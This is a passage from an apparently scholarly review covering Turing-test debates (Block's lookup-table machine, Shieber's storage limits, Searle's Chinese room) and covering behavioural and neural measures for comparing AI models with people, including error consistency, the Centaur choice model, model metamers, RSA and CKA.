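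Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott discusses, say that the logical possibility of a machine passing the test without thinking matters only if Turing was defining thinking, which he was not. He needed only the claim that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. McDermott agrees that Turing offered no definition but says he does not see what difference this makes. It makes a large difference to anyone who treats a pass as evidence. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though one can imagine a world full of smoke machines, and a lookup table bigger than the universe could not be in the next room. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test in much the same way, complaining in a passage that Shieber quotes of philosophers' "interminable arguing about imaginary counterexamples".

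Shieber first calculates how well a sample of conversations can show a general capacity for conversation. He compares sampling conversations to throwing darts at random at a board that is part red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, probably more than half of the board is red. Suppose a system has the capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and passes if it does so in three-quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random. A system without the capacity then has a probability of less than e^(−*k*/16) of passing, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

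Shieber then considers how much conversation a table could store. Every extra bit of conversation doubles the number of cases the table must cover, so a table with *S* bits of storage can cover only about log₂ *S* bits of conversation. On generous assumptions, he puts the capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that size could cover about 664 bits of conversation. At five bits a word, that is about 130 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

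A machine cannot fetch a reply from distant storage faster than light. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) takes this into account and further lowers the limit on the conversations a memorizing machine could cover, to about 27 seconds of speech. The limit is under six seconds for a machine a mile in radius with a trillion digits in every cubic centimetre. By the same formula, a machine with a terabyte of storage could cover every possible conversation of about nine words.

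So no real machine that holds a free conversation for several minutes uses a complete lookup table. Shieber adds that this defeats only Block's argument, and that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed.

Shieber's guarantee also depends on drawing the conversations at random from all possible ones, which real interrogators don't do. In Jones and Bergen's games, most of them made small talk. A program with stored replies to common questions and a few tricks for the rest would survive that sort of questioning much better than one would expect from Shieber's figures. Block proposed such a hybrid, combining a small number of trees with ELIZA's tricks. He noted that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so the machine need not be perfect. McDermott answers that nobody has come close to building one, and that anyone who thinks it would work has to show it. That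 seems right if the interrogator is demanding, but it is less clear if the interrogator only makes small talk.

Block also had a reply to the objection about the table's size, which Dennett had raised with him at a conference in 1978. Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity for sensible replies, provided the system avoids an exponential explosion. Block pointed out that this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, as psychologism does. Shieber accepts that the condition is internal, but argues that conversation plus some physics can establish whether a system meets it. Both can be right. An interrogator can learn from outside that she is not talking to a table, which tells her something about the process, but this does not rule out the other programs that would fit in the machine.

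### Is the machine really unintelligent?

Premise 3 rests on intuition. McDermott concedes that almost everyone shares it, but he thinks they get it by looking at the trivial search procedure and ignoring the table. Suppose some program models Aunt Bertha's mind, conscious experience aside. If it runs for only an hour, it can pass through only finitely many states. A programmer could mechanically rewrite the program so that each state it might reach has its own entry, with the next reply attached, which would produce Block's tree. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with beliefs, we should credit this optimised version with them too, so we cannot simply assume that the table is not intelligent.

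This is a good reason to distrust a snap judgement, but the rewriting may remove what matters. A child can work out 7 times 8 or read 56 off a chart on the wall. The chart is a multiplication procedure with all the work done in advance. A child who reads from it is not multiplying, although a teacher who hears only the answers cannot tell. Block and McDermott disagree about whether thinking is like multiplying in this respect, and neither has an independent measure of thinking that would settle the question.

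Shieber uses a comparison to explain why people's intuitions diverge. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, since having a cold means having the germ. A man who has chatted to you for an hour in perfect Italian cannot be faking fluency, because talking like that is what fluency is. Those who reject Turing's test think intelligence is like having a cold, and those who accept it think intelligence is like being fluent in Italian. Block grants that intuitions about strange machines are easy to manipulate, but he rests his case on the extreme simplicity of what his machine does.

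Another objection accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that we need to look inside it to tell. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 paper by Hanoch Ben-Yami, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals this. It is hard to see how it could do so during the hour-long test, since Block stipulates that every reply is sensible. After the hour, the table has no more replies, but Block answers that people have limits too. Nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years, and in principle the programmers could make the table last as long as a person does.

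### Whose intelligence is it?

Block accepts that the machine's replies show intelligence, but he attributes it to the programmers. If the machine makes a good pun, for example, the programmers can name the colleague who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

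McDermott uses the same idea against Block. If an actor in the next room types Aunt Bertha's replies during the conversation, that is cheating, like the hidden operator in Moor's example. If an enormous crowd of actors instead records, just before each of the interrogator's remarks, an answer to everything she might say, she is still talking to actors, with a slight delay. The crowd could work two remarks ahead, then three, and finally a whole conversation ahead. McDermott sees no point at which the cheating stops, so he disqualifies any table that people wrote. If he is right, such a table cannot be an example of a machine that passes the test without intelligence, because it was never a self-contained competitor.

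Block anticipated a similar objection in a footnote, where he argued that a table created by cosmic accident would be just as stupid because its processing would be just as elementary. This preserves the logic of his argument but adds a second nearly impossible assumption. The objection has more force when passing the test is treated as evidence of intelligence, because sensible replies are strong evidence that intelligence was involved somewhere in producing them, but weaker evidence about whose intelligence it was.

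That doubt carries over to language models in a milder form. They cannot contain a table of conversations, for Shieber's reason, but they learned to talk from text that people wrote. Block argues that a machine's intelligence is its own if its designers gave it general principles for learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence is its own however much the parents did to produce it. On his account, whether a language model's intelligence is its own depends on how far it works from general principles and how far it repeats the text it learned from, and one would have to examine the model to find out.

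### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) presents a thought experiment that people often confuse with Block's. The philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room where people pass him slips of Chinese writing. A rulebook in English tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the characters. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer likewise only handles symbols according to rules, so running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

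Block objects to one crude way of producing replies, whereas Searle's argument applies however sophisticated the rulebook is. Searle argues that following the rulebook is not enough for understanding, which requires that the symbols be about something for the system that uses them.

Defenders of machine understanding reply that Searle is only one part of the system. They say the whole system, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese, just as a brain understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. His opponents can reply that his head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, although he does not. Searle thinks only people already committed to the theory would believe this.

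The brain-simulator reply concerns brain similarity directly. It supposes that the program reproduces, synapse by synapse, how a Chinese speaker's neurons fire as the speaker reads the questions and answers them. In response, Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes produce the right answer, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's causal power to produce understanding.

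If that is right, a program could match every recording ever made from a human brain and still understand nothing. So rejecting Turing's test because of the Chinese room gives no reason to adopt neural alignment as a test of intelligence instead. The argument doesn't count against the claim that a system models human thought. Searle remarks that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, but meteorologists still find simulated storms very useful.

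Not every critic of Turing's test agrees with Searle. Shieber calls Searle's premise an article of faith. In 1981, Block suggested that a robot might not be thinking if it used a complete description of your psychology to work out the replies you would give. According to Shieber, Block had come to feel by 2002 that this passage went too far.

### Weak and strong equivalence

A scientist who wants a model of human thought needs to know whether the system performs a task the way people do. She can leave open whether it is intelligent or understands anything. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

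A child who adds in columns and a child who counts on her fingers are weakly equivalent as long as neither makes a mistake, because they give the same answers by different processes. Block's lookup-table machine is weakly equivalent to Aunt Bertha for an hour. Readers of McDermott may be willing to call the machine intelligent, but they would learn nothing from its lookups about how she thinks of what to say. So the argument that matching behaviour is not enough to model human thinking doesn't need a table that is impossible to build, or the intuition that such a machine is no more intelligent than a toaster.

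Feather and colleagues state this formally, using *f* for the process that turns a stimulus into internal activity and *g* for the process that turns that activity into behaviour. If *g*(*f*(*x*)) and *g*′(*f*′(*x*)) differ for some stimulus *x*, then *f* and *f*′ differ, or *g* and *g*′ do, but the difference in behaviour does not show which. For example, a paralysed person may have a normal *f* and have lost only *g*.

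Nor does the same behaviour show that *f* and *g* agree. The two routes to 2*x* + 2 were one example, and there is a recipe for making others out of any system. Take any reversible recoding *h* of the internal activity. Let the new system apply *h* after *f*, and undo it before *g*:

*f*′(*x*) = *h*(*f*(*x*)) and *g*′(*z*) = *g*(*h*⁻¹(*z*))

Suppose a system computes *f* and then *g*. A second system can recode the intermediate result with an invertible function *h*, so that *f*′(*x*) = *h*(*f*(*x*)), and undo the recoding in its next step, so that *g*′(*y*) = *g*(*h*⁻¹(*y*)). Then *g*′(*f*′(*x*)) = *g*(*h*⁻¹(*h*(*f*(*x*)))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), so the two systems behave identically. For example, suppose the original system adds 1 and then doubles, and *h* subtracts a number from 100. For an input of 3, the original system holds 4 inside and the recoded system holds 96, but both output 8. Because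 there are infinitely many possible recodings, any behaviour is compatible with infinitely many patterns of internal activity.

The difference in this example is arguably only one of notation, since 96 is 4 in another notation, and anyone who compares a network with a brain has to decide which differences of notation to ignore. But the formula also covers differences that are not just notation. For example, *f*′ could leave the input unchanged and *g*′ could look up the right output in a list. Block's machine works this way, and its only internal record of the conversation is the transcript so far.

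Different processes can in principle produce the same behaviour, but real systems might still have few good ways of doing a hard task. Feather and colleagues mention the view that large networks are converging on the same "platonic" representations, but they are unconvinced, because the best internal code depends on the hardware, and brains work under constraints quite unlike those on artificial systems. They leave open which biological constraints shape the code. If convergence turned out to be strong, good behaviour would be good evidence about a system's internal processes, though not proof.

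## Finer behavioural standards: errors, choices and movement

A judge in Turing's game reduces a whole conversation to one verdict. An experimenter can record far more of a system's behaviour, including which questions it gets wrong, how it chooses between options and how it moves a body. These details can distinguish processes that give the same right answers. For example, forgetting to carry a digit distinguishes a child who adds in columns from one who counts on her fingers.

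### The same mistakes

Two observers who each name 80 per cent of a set of pictures correctly may fail on different pictures, which would suggest that they recognise things in different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to detect this. The experimenter marks each observer right or wrong on every picture. The observed agreement, *O*, is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong.

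Accurate observers agree often even if they have nothing in common, because each is usually right. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the agreement to expect by chance is

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the observers fill:

κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Two observers who are each 80 per cent correct agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 per cent of pictures. If they actually agree on 74 per cent, κ is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. They then both fail on seven pictures in 100, compared with the four expected by chance. κ is 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when their errors overlap only by chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two equally accurate observers have a κ of 0.19 if one copies 19 per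 cent of her responses from the other and makes the rest independently.

A system that sees as people do should find the same pictures hard, so Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy. They don't treat them as sufficient, because two sorting programs can use different algorithms and return the same list. Calling consistent errors necessary also assumes that errors are systematic. If people failed only when they happened to blink, two people with the same strategy would have a κ near zero. Researchers therefore need the κ between two people as a baseline for judging the κ between a model and a person.

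In the 2020 experiments, the networks' errors overlapped with people's little more than chance would predict. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), with 90 people, 85,120 trials and 52 networks. They altered the pictures in 17 ways, for example by turning them into sketches or adding noise, and showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets. But they still failed on different pictures from people, while networks of very different design mostly failed on the same pictures as one another. Training on far more images brought the networks' errors closer to people's on five sets, including sketches and silhouettes. On the other twelve, the errors of more accurate networks were no closer to people's.

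Klein and colleagues recomputed these results with margins of error, which earlier papers had often left out. The gap between people and networks remained, but the data could not distinguish any network from its neighbours in the ranking. With 400 pictures, the 95 per cent interval around a single κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

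The gap has since narrowed. Imagen, a Google model that generates images, had made the most humanlike errors, and some researchers wondered whether the brain also recognises things by generating them. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noted that Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They narrowed the gap by blurring the pictures given to OpenCLIP, an ordinary recognition network, without changing its weights.

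| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 78% |

Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that scored best, which alone would have biased the result upward. But they also tried a filter based on 1979 measurements of the contrasts people can see in a brief flash, and it scored 0.365. Like blurring, the eye and early visual system remove fine detail, so the people and the network had in effect been seeing different pictures. The same network scored 0.28 or 0.37 depending on the images it was given, much as GPT-4.5's win rate depended on its prompt.

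In other recent tests, people still agree with one another more than models agree with them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports this for almost all of its models. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about pictures, the best κ between a model and people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the rest. However, agreement between people varies widely. Among the ten people who identified silhouettes for *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the average κ between two people was 0.489, but pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Whether a model agrees with people as much as they agree with one another therefore depends heavily on which people the researcher picks.

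A more basic difficulty grows as machines become more accurate than people. Suppose a person gets 72 per cent of pictures right and a network gets 95 per cent. They must disagree on at least 23 pictures in 100, so κ cannot exceed about 0.24, even if the person also fails on every picture that the network gets wrong. A perfect network has a κ of 0 with any fallible person. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible κ on their benchmark is 0.674, and that reaching it requires getting a third of the pictures wrong. This requirement is reasonable in a test of whether a network models human vision, because a good model of people has to make their mistakes, but it would be perverse in a test of whether the network is intelligent.

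### Predicting people's choices

Error consistency records only whether answers are right or wrong. Many psychology experiments have no right answer on each trial, so researchers look at which option a person chooses. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model, Centaur, to predict such choices across much of the field. They transcribed 160 experiments by hand into a plain-text dataset, Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. In a typical one, a participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts she has to discover.

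Binz and colleagues then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that participant so far. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only an added set, equal to 0.15 per cent of their number. They held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

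Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One study replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for a specialised model (lower is better). On a task with three slot machines, Centaur scored 0.42, while a specialised model fitted to the two-machine version scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play on its own, feeding its choices back to it. On a two-machine task, it earned about as much as people did and explored the uncertain option to a similar degree. It predicted people's choices in economic games 64 per cent of the time but an artificial player's only 35 per cent, so it had learned something more specific than how to continue any sequence.

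Researchers disagree about whether any of this explains human choices. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had tested Centaur severely, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple manipulations because it lacks the basic limits of human cognition. They add that even without these faults, Centaur would not explain why people choose as they do.

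Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and removed information that a person would need to do them. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It still beat them on two when only the list of past choices remained. Its score got significantly worse each time, so it was making some use of the missing text.

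The order to choose J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the transcript that followed showed a participant choosing other letters, and a model trained to predict that participant would do better by ignoring the order. The bare list of choices is stronger evidence. A model with no information about the task can predict from such a list only by using the participant's habits, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. If those habits are enough to beat the specialised models, then part of Centaur's lead comes from patterns that those models leave out and that have nothing to do with how people solve the task.

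In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is too flexible to be a theory. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. They also note that the original experiments used pictures and time limits, and that nobody had tested people on the text versions for a direct comparison. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that, as with the lookup table, comparing outputs alone would rate a system that thinks and one that does not as equal if their outputs matched.

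Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and they give an example of how it might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated good or bad. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people had picked the product with more good ratings and, when the products tied, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers wrote this rule as a small program and compared it with Centaur on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Centaur fit better, scoring 72.5 against the rule's 181.7 (lower is better).

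The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule, which takes a weighted average of the two considerations on every choice, scored 71.7. The explanation here is the new rule, which can be stated in one sentence. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers see that there was something left to explain and where to look for it. Centaur can be useful in this way even if people do not choose as it does.

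### When every model fits

Centaur's extra training fitted it to human choices, and researchers do something similar on a smaller scale when they adjust a network to human data before scoring it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the network that scores best after such an adjustment is the right one. Nobody knows which network is right for real people, so they compared networks in cases where they knew the answer.

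They started from a set of human judgements called THINGS odd-one-out. On each trial a person sees three photographs of objects, from a pool of 1,854, and picks the one that fits least with the others. Avitan and Golan took 20 vision networks and recorded each one's final-layer activations for every photograph. They then multiplied these activations by a matrix of weights, *W*, which can strengthen, weaken and mix the units. A network with 1,000 units gets a matrix of a million weights. The similarity of two photographs, *S*, is the sum of the products of their adjusted activations, unit by unit. The more alike two photographs are, the more likely the third is to be the odd one out:

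P(*a* is odd) = *w*(*b*,*c*) / [*w*(*a*,*b*) + *w*(*a*,*c*) + *w*(*b*,*c*)]

Here *w* is the number e raised to the power *S*/*T* for that pair of photographs, and the constant *T* sets how random the choices are. If *T* = 1, a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to a car, then the car is the odd one out with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or about 79 per cent.

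Avitan and Golan chose each network's *W* to fit 4.5 million human judgements. After fitting, several networks predicted human judgements almost as well as the variation between people allows. None was significantly better than all the others, so the comparison could not identify which network sees objects as people do.

In each contest, Avitan and Golan used one fitted network to generate artificial judgements, with *T* set so that they were as variable as real people's. They then returned all 20 networks to their original state, fitted each one to the artificial judgements from scratch, and scored its predictions on new photographs. If the method works, the network that generated the judgements should predict best. They ran 600 contests at each of 18 data set sizes, from 50 judgements to 4.2 million. Picking a winner at random would be right 5 per cent of the time.

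With a few thousand judgements, the true source won fewer than 20 per cent of the contests. With 100,000, a large experiment by ordinary standards, it won fewer than half, and even with 4.2 million it won fewer than 80 per cent. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help, and adding ten more networks cut the rate to about 70 per cent. Even on the broader question of which of three kinds of training the source had received, the method was right only 73.7 per cent of the time. The mistakes were systematic, with a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly winning contests that other networks should have won.

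Fitting models to human judgements removes the differences between them that the comparison is supposed to measure. Suppose one network groups photographs mainly by colour and another groups them mainly by kind of object, as people do, but each keeps some of the information the other relies on. Fitting reduces the weight given to colour in the first network until the two make nearly the same predictions, so their scores no longer show which was closer to people before fitting.

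This explains ties, but another network often predicted the judgements better than the network that had generated them. Avitan and Golan found that this was most common when fitting had changed the generating network a great deal. The fitting procedure may explain why, since it penalises any *W* that departs from leaving the network unchanged. If a network began unlike people, a large change must be estimated again from noisy data, against that penalty, whereas a network that began close to people needs only a small one. Networks whose adjusted activations varied along many independent dimensions were also hard to recover.

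The obvious remedy is to fit less, either by leaving the activations unchanged or by scaling each unit up or down without mixing it with others. Avitan and Golan found that these options made the true source easier to identify but made the networks much worse at predicting human judgements. A researcher who always picks the method with the best predictions will therefore end up with the one that is worst at telling models apart. These results come from one task and one set of networks, and Avitan and Golan do not claim that the problem is equally bad for brain recordings. Their tests were easier than real research in one respect, because the true source was always among the candidates, whereas no network in a real study is the human visual system.

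### Stimuli built to separate models

Avitan and Golan recommend better stimuli as well as better metrics. Well-trained networks mostly agree about ordinary photographs, so testing them on more of these adds little. Similarly, in the philosophy of severe testing, a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim if the claim were false. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) applies this standard to vision networks, following Bowers and colleagues, who call the evidence that networks recognise objects as people do "remarkably weak".

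Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had already built more demanding stimuli in *Controversial stimuli* (2020). They started with networks that agreed on normal pictures of handwritten digits or small objects. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels of an image until two networks confidently classified it differently, for example one as a 3 and the other as a 7. People's judgements of such an image cannot match both networks, so each image is evidence against at least one of them. The networks that best matched human judgements had learned what the images themselves look like as well as which label goes with each, though no network fully explained the judgements. This supports the generative idea without relying on Imagen's errors.

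Model metamers, by contrast, are different stimuli that a single model cannot tell apart. In colour vision, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They took a natural picture or sound and recorded one layer's response to it. Then they started from noise and changed it step by step until the layer responded in almost the same way as to the original. From that layer onwards the network treats the two as the same, so it gives both the same label.

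If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers too. Metamers made from the late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, in both vision and hearing. Changing how the networks were trained made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Other networks also had trouble with the metamers that people found hard, so each network seems to ignore some things that are specific to it and go beyond what the task requires. Networks that scored well on standard comparisons with brain recordings did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers.

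An experimenter needs the network's activations to make a metamer, but needs only behavioural responses from the people who judge it. The test finds only differences that people detect and the network does not, so experimenters need other stimuli to find differences that only the network detects.

### Movement

Every test described so far presents a stimulus and records a response. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed adding an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of its living counterpart. The test varies by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues suggest starting with worms and flies and moving through fish and rodents to primates,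 using the large sets of movement data that biologists have already collected.

They argue that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and very little time on abstract thought, so a machine that matched an animal would already have most of what human intelligence needs. Progress has not followed that order, since GPT-4.5 passed for human in conversation without a body. This is evidence against the forecast more than against the test, which measures abilities that a typed conversation cannot.

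The proposal leaves each group of researchers to settle the details, including how close the match must be. Human judges would be a poor choice, because they judged eye movements badly in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and few people are more familiar with beavers than with eyes. Statistical comparison with recorded animals would be stricter, but researchers would have to establish how much the animals differ from one another.

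Researchers have since built parts of such animals. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to control a realistic simulated rat body so that it reproduced the recorded movements of real rats. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) did much the same for a fruit fly that walks and flies, in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. Both teams trained their networks to copy recorded movement, not to decide when to look for food or run from a threat. Aldarondo and colleagues also recorded neural activity in the rats' brains. The network's activity predicted this neural activity better than any feature of the rats' own movements did.

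## Measures of similarity between a network's activity and a brain's

The virtual rat's network predicted activity in real rats' brains, but such claims depend on how researchers match artificial units to neurons. Early researchers did this by eye. *Model-Brain Mapping Methods* (Kazemian, 2025) describes a 1988 study in which Zipser and Andersen trained a small network to compute an object's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the position of the eyes. They plotted the units' responses beside those of neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex, found them remarkably similar, and admitted that the comparison "contains an element of subjectivity".

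Researchers now use a numerical score to measure how similar a network's activity is to a brain's. In a typical case, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, used fMRI recordings of ten people watching 1,102 three-second video clips and ran 47 networks on the same clips. They averaged each person's responses over repeated showings of a clip to reduce noise. They used 1,000 of the clips to make choices such as which layer of a network to compare with which brain area, then scored the chosen layer on the other 102.

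The hardest choice is which rule to use for lining up the network's table of responses with the brain's. The neuroscientist Alex Williams writes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that a recent review counted well over 30 such rules. The four below represent the main approaches.

### Comparing dissimilarities

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, avoided the question of which unit corresponds to which voxel. Their method, RSA, first compares the stimuli with one another inside each system. If *x*ᵢ is the list of activations that stimulus *i* evokes, the dissimilarity of stimuli *i* and *j* is usually

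*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *r* is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one rises in exact proportion as the other falls. A hundred photographs make 4,950 pairs, so each system yields a list of 4,950 dissimilarities, however many units or voxels it has. The RSA score is the correlation between the network's list and the brain's.

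For a brain area and two models, the table gives invented dissimilarities among photographs of a cat and a dog on grass and of a car and a bus on a road.

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| cat–car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| cat–bus | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| dog–car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| dog–bus | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| car–bus | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

To correlate the brain with model A, we subtract each column's average from its entries, multiply the resulting columns row by row and add the products, which gives 0.462. We then divide by the square root of the product of the resulting columns' sums of squares, √(0.668 × 0.348) = 0.482, to get a score of about 0.96.

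Model B detects only whether the background is grass or road, yet it scores about 0.99 by the same calculation. All the animals stand on grass and all the vehicles on a road, so the background alone reproduces the brain's grouping. A photograph of a dog on a road would reveal the difference between Model B and the brain. Such coincidences also occur in real picture sets, and *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows how easily they can produce high RSA scores.

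### Predicting each neuron

The second approach asks whether a network's activations contain enough information to reconstruct each neuron's responses. The researcher predicts a neuron's response to stimulus *s* with a weighted sum of the activations of *p* units:

*ŷ*(*s*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ(*s*)

She chooses the weights separately for each neuron, to fit its responses to some of the stimuli. She then tests the prediction on the others, often with

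*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the recorded response and *ȳ* its average. *R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. This is linear predictivity, and the summary for a brain area is usually the average or median over its neurons.

Testing on new stimuli is essential. Suppose a neuron fires 9, 8, 2 and 1 times for the cat, dog, car and bus, and a network has four units, each of which responds with an activation of 1 to just one of those photographs. The weights 9, 8, 2 and 1 reproduce the neuron's responses exactly, although the network's activity reflects nothing that a cat and a dog have in common. For a photograph of a fox, no unit responds and the prediction is 0, but the neuron probably fires about as often as it did for the dog. Researchers also commonly use ridge regression, which discourages this kind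 of memorising by penalising large weights.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, used linear predictivity to compare networks with monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last main stage of the pathway with which primates recognise objects. They recorded from 168 IT sites while the monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects. They placed each object on a randomly chosen background so that a model could not gain by registering only backgrounds. The top layer of a network they had built to recognise objects predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance, the variation in responses that is not recording noise. That was nearly twice as much as the best earlier model predicted. They used the neural data only to fit the weights that combined the network's outputs into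 predictions, not to train the network itself.

A prediction score measures how well a network's activity predicts a brain's responses, so a high score does not mean that the brain's responses would predict the network's activity. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives the same score whichever system comes first.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to the comparison of one artificial network with another, where it has become the standard measure. Neuroscientists now use it for brains too. In its usual, linear form, the researcher first subtracts each unit's average activation over all the stimuli. For every pair of stimuli, she then multiplies the two lists of activations unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives a table of similarities,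 *K*, for the network, and another, *L*, for the brain, and

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA gives a score from 0 to 1. It resembles RSA but uses similarities instead of dissimilarities. Williams points out that the two are formally equivalent if RSA includes an extra step that subtracts averages.

The tables include each stimulus's similarity to itself, which inflates CKA when units far outnumber stimuli, as they usually do in brain comparisons. Suppose two networks of 4,096 units each respond at random to 100 photographs. A photograph's similarity to itself is a sum of 4,096 squares, all positive, while its similarity to another photograph is a sum of positive and negative products that mostly cancel. Both tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA comes out at about 0.98 even though the two networks' responses are unrelated. *Correcting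 Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns of this bias, which a corrected formula removes.

### Matching single units

RSA and CKA compare whole patterns of activity, so they do not measure what any single unit responds to. For example, if one unit in a network responds to cats and another to cars, a cat photograph might evoke the activations (1, 0) and a car photograph (0, 1). Rotating these two points by 45 degrees about the origin gives a second network with the activations (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), in which the second unit responds equally to both photographs. Every product in the CKA table stays the same, so CKA rates the two networks as identical. The distance between the points also stays the same, so RSA rates them as identical too, provided the researcher measures dissimilarity by straight-line distance.

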